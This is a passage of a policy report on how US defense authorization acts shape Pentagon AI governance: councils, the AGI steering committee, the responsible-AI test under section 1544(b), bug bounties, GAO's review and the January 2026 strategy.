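Sources disagree about whether the House bill also included the council. The law firm summary Akin Gump's *Lawmakers Advance Artificial Intelligence Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bill* states that both chambers' bills did, whereas CSET lists the provision only in the Senate's. CSET is probably right, since it gives section numbers for each chamber. After passing its own bill, the Senate replaced the text of the House's bill, H.R. 2670, with it, as a later issue of the Congressional Record (2023) shows. One version of H.R. 2670 therefore did contain the council, which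 may explain the confusion.

The House bill would instead have required the Pentagon to certify within a year that it had issued guidance, as GAO had recommended, to improve collaboration among the many bodies working on AI. It also proposed the $125 million contracting cap, which never became law.

### AI models that adversaries could use

Congress expanded the council's duties in section 225 of the FY2025 act, printed in ETO AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 225*. The council must identify AI models and advanced AI technologies that could threaten national security if an adversary gained access to them. It must also develop strategies to keep adversary countries from accessing and using "potent" models without authorization, and recommend legislation or administrative action on AI to Congress and other agencies.

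The original ten duties concern the Pentagon's own use of AI, but the models that section 225 covers may belong to private companies that the council has no authority over. The council cannot make a company protect its model weights, the numbers learned in training that a thief could copy to run the model, and it does not control exports. This may be why Congress let it make recommendations to other agencies, an unusual role for an internal Pentagon body.

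Section 225 does not define a "potent" model or set a deadline for the first assessment. It requires no separate report, so the council could meet its reporting duty with a few paragraphs in its regular report. It is unclear which member of Congress proposed the section. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, welcomed the section in *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* as one of several provisions that support AI safety.

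### The AI workforce and the target recognition contest

Section 1513 called for career paths for AI specialists in December 2022. A year later, GAO reported that the Pentagon still had not formally defined or identified its AI workforce. Without knowing who was in that workforce, the department could not assess its condition or forecast how many people it would need.

Congress responded in section 221 of the FY2025 act, which ETO AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 221* reprints. The Secretary had until April 30, 2025, to appoint a civilian as Chief Digital Engineering Recruitment and Management Officer. This officer must define the AI workforce, mark AI jobs in the department's personnel databases and develop a qualification program for them. The post expires on September 30, 2030. The Secretary also had to brief the defense committees by August 20, 2025, on which positions need AI skills and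 what the department will require in future. GAO had found that the Pentagon could not answer either question.

Section 221 does not mention the CDAO. The under secretary for personnel and readiness already led work on career paths under section 1513, and the Governing Council runs the education program, so another official is now responsible for a large part of the same problem. But having one person in charge gives Congress an official to question if the Pentagon still cannot count its AI staff.

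Section 235 required the CDAO to develop a venue and testing process for comparing automated target recognition algorithms by June 1, 2025, according to a summary by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which runs AGORA. These algorithms pick out objects such as vehicles in images from drones and other sensors, and competing products are hard to compare if each developer tests on its own data. By September 1, the Pentagon had to test the algorithms from Replicator, its program to field large numbers of inexpensive autonomous systems. A common test would give the CDAO evidence that may persuade the military services more than another piece of guidance.

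### The FY2026 steering committee

Section 1535 of the FY2026 act required the Secretary to establish a second senior body on AI, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, by April 1, 2026. The committee must write policy for AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including systems that approach or achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI). The section does not define AGI. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) used IBM's definition, a system that could match or exceed human cognitive abilities on any task.

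The table compares the two bodies. Its entries for the new one are based on the text in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025).

| | Governing Council | Steering committee |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | CDAO | Deputy Secretary and Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Military members | Joint Staff J-6 | Second-ranking officers of the services and the National Guard Bureau |
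| Main subject | The Pentagon's use of data and AI; models that adversaries could exploit | Future AI systems, including AGI |
| Minimum meetings | Two each fiscal year | One every three months |
| Reports to Congress | At least every 18 months | One by January 31, 2027, with the unclassified part made public |
| End date | None | December 31, 2027 |

The committee and the council overlap. The CDAO and three under secretaries sit on both. The committee must propose ethical and technical guardrails for advanced AI, while the council issues ethics guidance for AI in general. The committee must also study the threat from adversaries' advanced AI and develop defenses, which is close to the council's work under section 225. A model stolen from an American company would concern both. Section 1535 does not mention the council or explain how the two should divide the work.

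The committee will probably lead on the most advanced systems for as long as it exists, because the Deputy Secretary can settle disputes that the CDAO cannot. A third body has some of the same duties. Section 1533 of the FY2026 act (unrelated to the FY2025 section with that number) puts the CDAO in charge of a team that assesses the department's AI models, according to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025). The Congressional Research Service notes that the team's assessment framework must cover compliance with the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, another subject on which the council issues guidance.

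Rounds had proposed a similar committee in July 2025, in the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025). That committee had AGI in its name and the same April 2026 deadline. In its summary, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which helped shape both chambers' versions, traces the final text to section 1626 of the Senate's bill and section 235 of the House's.

### Proposals to give the CDAO responsibility for AGI

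In March 2026, With Honor Action (2026), a group that promotes bipartisan national security bills, asked allied senators to add the threats from AGI to the CDAO's responsibilities in the FY2027 act. Its description of the change closely resembles the opening of the amendment Harrigan offered in the House that June, so the two may come from the same draft.

Harrigan's version is much more detailed. It defines AGI as systems that match or exceed human experts across many fields, including cyber offense, weapons-related science and self-improvement. The CDAO would define tiers of AGI, run wargames on how it could cause a crisis, and plan how the Pentagon would work with AI developers and computing providers if one occurred. It would also study whether the Pentagon should build AGI itself in a centralized, highly secure project. A new analytical cell would track China's progress.

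Several of these duties would duplicate the council's work under section 225, especially the plans to protect model weights and keep dangerous systems from adversaries. But Harrigan would assign them to the CDAO personally, with performance benchmarks and annual reports to Congress, which would make neglect easier to spot. Staffing could be a problem, because at least half of the technical staff on AGI would need graduate-level education or equivalent experience in AI or a related field, and the office had already left most of its responsible AI oversight positions unfilled.

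## The responsible AI test and the generative AI tasks

In section 1544(b) of the FY2024 act, Congress required a process, run through the CDAO, for testing the AI that the Pentagon uses and withdrawing any that fails and cannot be fixed. The Governing Council also issues guidance on AI ethics, but that guidance does not remove faulty systems from service. Section 1544(a) gave the Secretary 14 more tasks, several of them on generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Everything in the section was due within 120 days of enactment, by April 20, 2024.

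### How the test works

The text in AGORA sets out four steps:

1. The CDAO validates and selects a framework for testing AI that puts "responsible artificial intelligence principles" into practice.
2. The Pentagon writes clear criteria for complying with the framework and assesses the AI it uses against them.
3. If a technology does not comply, the Pentagon reports it and tries to fix it.
4. If the fix fails, the Pentagon stops using the technology "until effective remediation is achievable".

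Congress did not define the principles. It presumably meant the five that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. (A governable system is one that people can switch off when it misbehaves.)

Suppose the Army uses a system that marks military vehicles in drone video, and the CDAO's framework allows it to mistake at most 2 percent of civilian vehicles for military ones in any terrain where the Army uses it. (The numbers in this example are invented.) In tests, the error rate is 1 percent in desert and 5 percent in snow, so the system fails. The Army reports this and retrains the model on more footage of snow, but the rate there falls only to 3 percent, which is still too high. If the developers have no better fix, the Army must stop using the system.

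It is less clear whether the Army must also stop using the system in the desert, because Congress wrote only that the Pentagon must discontinue "the use of the technology". The Army could argue that a ban on using the system in snow is an effective fix, which seems sensible as long as commanders obey it. The word "achievable" is also vague. Read literally, it would let the Army switch the system back on once a fix is possible, even if nobody has made it yet.

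The choice of framework matters more than either ambiguity. The CDAO could have picked one that applied the 2 percent limit to all terrain combined. If four fifths of the civilian vehicles in the test were in the desert, the system's original error rate would then average 1.8 percent, and it would pass without retraining.

Section 1544(b) does not specify who performs the assessments or how often, or how long a Component has to fix a failure. It also applies to AI "used by" the Pentagon, so a program could arguably wait until after fielding its AI to have it assessed.

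### The House proposal

Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, proposed the test in June 2023 in a package of amendments published under the name of the Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation (2023). The Armed Services Committee approved it. The aim was to give service members a formal way to report errors and bias in AI, including in combat, according to DefenseScoop's *House lawmakers want DOD to create a process for reporting and retiring irresponsible AI* (2023).

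The House passed the proposal as section 220 of its bill, which the bill-tracking site Bill Sponsor reproduces. The section follows Jacobs's text almost exactly but adds that the criteria must account for weaknesses in military systems that Chinese or Russian AI could exploit. Negotiators kept that clause in the final act but changed much of the rest.

| | House bill | Final act |
|---|---|---|
| Question for each technology | Is it "functioning responsibly"? | Does it comply with the framework the CDAO selected? |
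| Deadline | Start within 120 days, finish within one year | Finish within 120 days |
| Briefing to Congress | Within 160 days, with an explanation of the criteria | Within 150 days, on implementation generally |
| Final report to Congress | Within one year | None |

The final wording is easier to apply, because engineers can check a system against a written standard but may not agree on whether it functions responsibly. However, the final act lets the CDAO choose the standard, and the CDAO's main job is to spread AI through the department. Jacobs's version also required the Pentagon to explain its criteria to Congress and report on them after a year. Without those two requirements, the committees had only one briefing, due by May 20, 2024, to find out whether the CDAO had chosen a weak framework.

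Jacobs also got only part of the reporting channel she wanted for troops. The Pentagon must tell people who use AI in military operations about the process, but neither version specifies how soldiers would report a problem or what protection they would have.

It is unclear which framework, if any, the CDAO selected to satisfy section 1544(b).

### The 14 tasks

The tasks in section 1544(a) came from the Senate. Its Armed Services Committee had put a broad review of the Pentagon's AI strategy in section 222 of its bill, as Kaushik, Alexander and Titus (2023), in *FY24 NDAA AI Tracker*, recorded for the Federation of American Scientists. Four of the tasks in the final act deal with generative AI or with attacks on and by AI systems:

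- a strategic plan for developing, using and securing generative AI, including a policy on using it and on defending against adversaries who use it
- a plan to protect AI models, data and algorithms from theft and tampering during training, development and operation
- a plan to identify relevant commercial large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots) and make them available, as appropriate, on classified networks
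- a plan to defend the Pentagon's people and systems against adversarial AI, which must identify who can supply its red teams with the tools they need

The remaining tasks included issuing guidance on how the CDAO would use the new power to "access and control" Component data. The guidance was the obvious place to define "control", which Congress had not done. The Secretary also had to clarify when people must intervene if an algorithm proposes offensive or lethal courses of action. Another task was to set a policy for contracting officials on protecting companies' intellectual property when the Pentagon combines their algorithms with its own.

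The Pentagon met at least one of Congress's deadlines, which was to establish procedures for periodically reviewing the 2018 AI strategy or its successor. The CDAO replaced that strategy in November 2023, and in March 2024 it shared guidance that described an annual review. GAO accepted the guidance as satisfying one of its earlier recommendations.

In November 2024, seven months after the deadline for section 1544, the Pentagon's inspector general's office (DoD OIG) found that the CDAO's office was overdue with two other pieces of work, an implementation plan for the 2023 strategy and a policy on AI. Other parts of the Pentagon did not clearly know what the office was responsible for, and the missing policy had caused confusion between the CDAO and the CIO. The February 2022 memo on role clarity should have prevented this confusion.

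The Pentagon had not finished labeling AI jobs in its personnel records, which made it harder to assess workforce needs. Congress later tried to solve this problem with section 221 of the FY2025 act. In August 2024, the Pentagon told GAO that it would label the jobs by September 2026 but needed more money to finish. It had given GAO no further information by September 2025.

### The task force and GenAI.mil

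The Pentagon had started working on generative AI before Congress acted. Hicks created Task Force Lima under the CDAO in August 2023 to identify the technology's potential uses and risks. The task force closed in December 2024, and the office then set up the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell with the Defense Innovation Unit to run pilot projects. The task force addressed much of what Congress wanted in the strategic plan, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon delivered the plan.

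GenAI.mil opened a year later, in December 2025, with Google's Gemini as its first model. It gave the Pentagon's ordinary staff access to a commercial model, a bigger practical change than most of the documents in section 1544(a) could have produced. But it started with unclassified work, so its launch did not meet the requirement for classified networks. Commercial models reached those networks separately, and Anthropic's Claude was running on some of them before GenAI.mil opened.

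A user on a classified network needs access to the model and also a way to check it. When GAO surveyed Pentagon organizations in 2025, a Marine Corps respondent reported that the tools for Responsible AI were not available in the classified environment, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

### The bug bounty, the prize and the study

A bug bounty program pays outsiders for finding flaws in software. In section 1542, Congress gave the CDAO until June 19, 2024, to develop one for foundational AI models that the Pentagon was bringing into its operations. Congress defined these as adaptive generative models that train on broad sets of unlabeled data and can do different tasks with minimal fine-tuning. The model behind a chatbot would qualify, but the vehicle-spotting system probably would not, because it does one job and learns from labeled images.

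The CDAO "shall" develop the bounty program but only "may" carry it out. Under another clause, the Pentagon need not run the program before adopting a model. Even developing it depended on appropriations. The CDAO could therefore have complied by designing a program and briefing Congress on it by December 22, 2024. The Secretary must ensure that contracts allow participation in the bounty, but only "as may be appropriate". That qualifier could weaken the program considerably, because a company may not want strangers attacking its model and the Pentagon cannot easily test a model in depth without the company's help.

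The office ran events of this kind. In January 2024, it opened a bounty for finding bias in large language models. The act had become law only about five weeks earlier, so the office had probably already planned the bounty. A year later, it announced the results of an exercise in which more than 200 medical staff and analysts tested chatbots for use in military medicine and recorded over 800 possible weaknesses and biases.

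Congress put the under secretary for research and engineering in charge of the section 1543 prize competition for detection and watermarking. Detection means identifying content that generative AI has produced, and watermarking means embedding data in the content that marks it as AI-generated. A military unit that receives a forged video of a general ordering a retreat needs detection, because the forger is unlikely to have added a watermark. Watermarks are more useful for keeping track of what the Pentagon and its suppliers generate.

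The competition had to be established by September 17, 2024, and the authority for it expired on December 31, 2025. That left less than 16 months for a program meant to move technology from prototype to production.

The vulnerability study in section 1545 was due by December 22, 2024, with an interim briefing from the CDAO six months earlier. It had to examine risks to the privacy, security and accuracy of military AI, and whether the Pentagon had the facilities and staff to keep testing for them. Congress also asked two questions that look farsighted for 2023: how several AI systems might behave when they interact, and how giving systems more "agency" would affect the Pentagon's ability to notice new and complex behavior. By 2025, one of the AI uses GAO examined was agentic, meaning that the system could carry out multi-step tasks by itself.

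Senators Schumer, Rounds, Young and Heinrich, the Senate's "Group of Four" on AI, proposed both the study and the bug bounty in a package of amendments. DefenseScoop's *Lawmakers pass AI ‘Group of Four’ amendments package in Senate NDAA* reports that the Senate wanted the CDAO to carry out the study with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Energy Department and the White House science office, among others. The final act assigns the study to the Secretary and names no partners. Akin Gump attributes the bug bounty to both chambers' bills, but Kaushik and colleagues list it only in the Senate's. The two sources disagree in the same way about the Governing Council.

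It is unclear whether the Pentagon held the competition or finished the study. Congress asked for the results in briefings and a report to its committees but did not require the Pentagon to publish them.

### GAO's review of Responsible AI

The Senate Armed Services Committee asked GAO to examine the Pentagon's Responsible AI program in Senate Report 118-188, which accompanied its FY2025 bill. GAO published the resulting report, *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-107837), on October 14, 2026.

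GAO measured progress mostly against the Pentagon's own plans. A May 2021 memo had set six tenets for Responsible AI, and a 2022 document called the Pathway turned them into 64 lines of effort, each with an office in charge. The CDAO provides policy and guidance, and the Components carry out most of the efforts. The Components first had to name people to lead this work. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 efforts were incomplete, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

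From June to August 2025, GAO surveyed the five military services other than the Coast Guard, three defense agencies, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. Each answered questions about one use of AI. Nine of the 10 had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to. But four said that none of the requirements for their system matched the Responsible AI tenets, and four had not identified their system's operational risks. Seven expected to monitor their system's outputs continuously after deployment, and the other three did not know whether anyone would.

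GAO cautions that 10 cases cannot represent the whole department, which had reported 378 AI uses by February 2026 and probably had more. GAO asked about the tenets, not section 1544(b), so the survey cannot establish whether the CDAO's process exists. Still, if a common test had been in force across the Pentagon for a year, fewer respondents would probably have been unsure about something as basic as monitoring.

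The Responsible AI Working Council, which is meant to coordinate this work, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on AI risk. Bot Mutiny reports that GAO heard that Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating their share of the Pathway, and that the Air Force struggled to learn what others were doing while it built its own oversight structure. Officials from four organizations told GAO that collaboration would have helped with problems they met during the gap. The council has since resumed meeting, but it has no charter, and GAO warned that it could lapse again.

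Staffing may be the harder problem. A 2023 memo set out 10 posts for the CDAO's Responsible AI Division, including an AI ethicist, and three are filled. CDAO officials told GAO that the division was unlikely to fill the rest while the office restructured after the 2025 realignment. If the three staff split the 378 reported uses evenly, each would have 126. A division of that size can write guidance and advise, but it cannot test many systems itself, so any assessments under section 1544(b) would depend on the Components that own the systems.

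GAO recommended that the CDAO write a charter for the council, setting out roles, responsibilities and a meeting schedule, and that it address the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations by email. GAO lists both as open and has set no completion date. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out earlier GAO recommendations on AI collaboration and the AI workforce, which were still open in May 2026. Turning to Congress instead of just asking the department again is unusual, and a defense authorization act would be the natural place for such an order.

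### The January 2026 strategy

In 2022, the Pentagon presented Responsible AI as a way to speed up adoption, reasoning that troops would use systems they trusted. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy kept the goal of speed but changed what "responsible" required. According to GAO's summary, Responsible AI would now use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The strategy also made a model's "objectivity" a primary criterion for buying it and required the CDAO to revise existing AI policy to match.

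The older principles concern how a system behaves and who answers for it, while the new requirement concerns a supplier's terms of use. A commander can't infer much about a model's reliability from its terms, or the reverse, because a model with no restrictions on its use could still mistake a school bus for a troop carrier, and a very reliable model could come with terms that forbid some lawful uses.

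Hegseth defends the change by arguing that elected officials and the law, not a software company, should decide what the military may do. That is reasonable as far as it goes, but the law is a low standard for a new technology, and the Pentagon adopted its ethical principles to hold AI to a higher one. The dispute soon involved Anthropic, which refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. In October 2026, Anthropic asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear its challenge to the designation, Bot Mutiny reported.

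Hegseth could not repeal section 1544(b) by memo, and in October 2026 GAO still described Responsible AI as the way the Pentagon implements its 2020 ethical principles. But Congress tied the test to "responsible artificial intelligence principles" without defining them. A CDAO who followed the new strategy could select a framework that gives weight to unrestricted use and little to reliability, and plausibly claim to have complied with the act.

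### Model assessment in the FY2026 act

The FY2026 act seems to add to the test rather than replace it. Under section 1533 of that act, the framework for assessing models must cover the Pentagon's ethical principles. This makes the principles harder for the CDAO to leave out than under section 1544(b), which does not name them.

Section 1533 concerns models, while section 1544(b) covers any AI "technology" in use, which can include the equipment and software around a model. For instance, the model in the vehicle-spotting system might do well on clear test footage, but the fielded system might fail because its cameras send blurred images or its display doesn't show how uncertain the model's output is. An assessment of the model alone could miss both faults.

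The CDAO could reduce the duplication by also using the new framework for the older test, with extra checks for the rest of the system. Section 1544(b) lets the CDAO make that choice, and its requirement to stop using AI that fails would then apply to AI tested this way.
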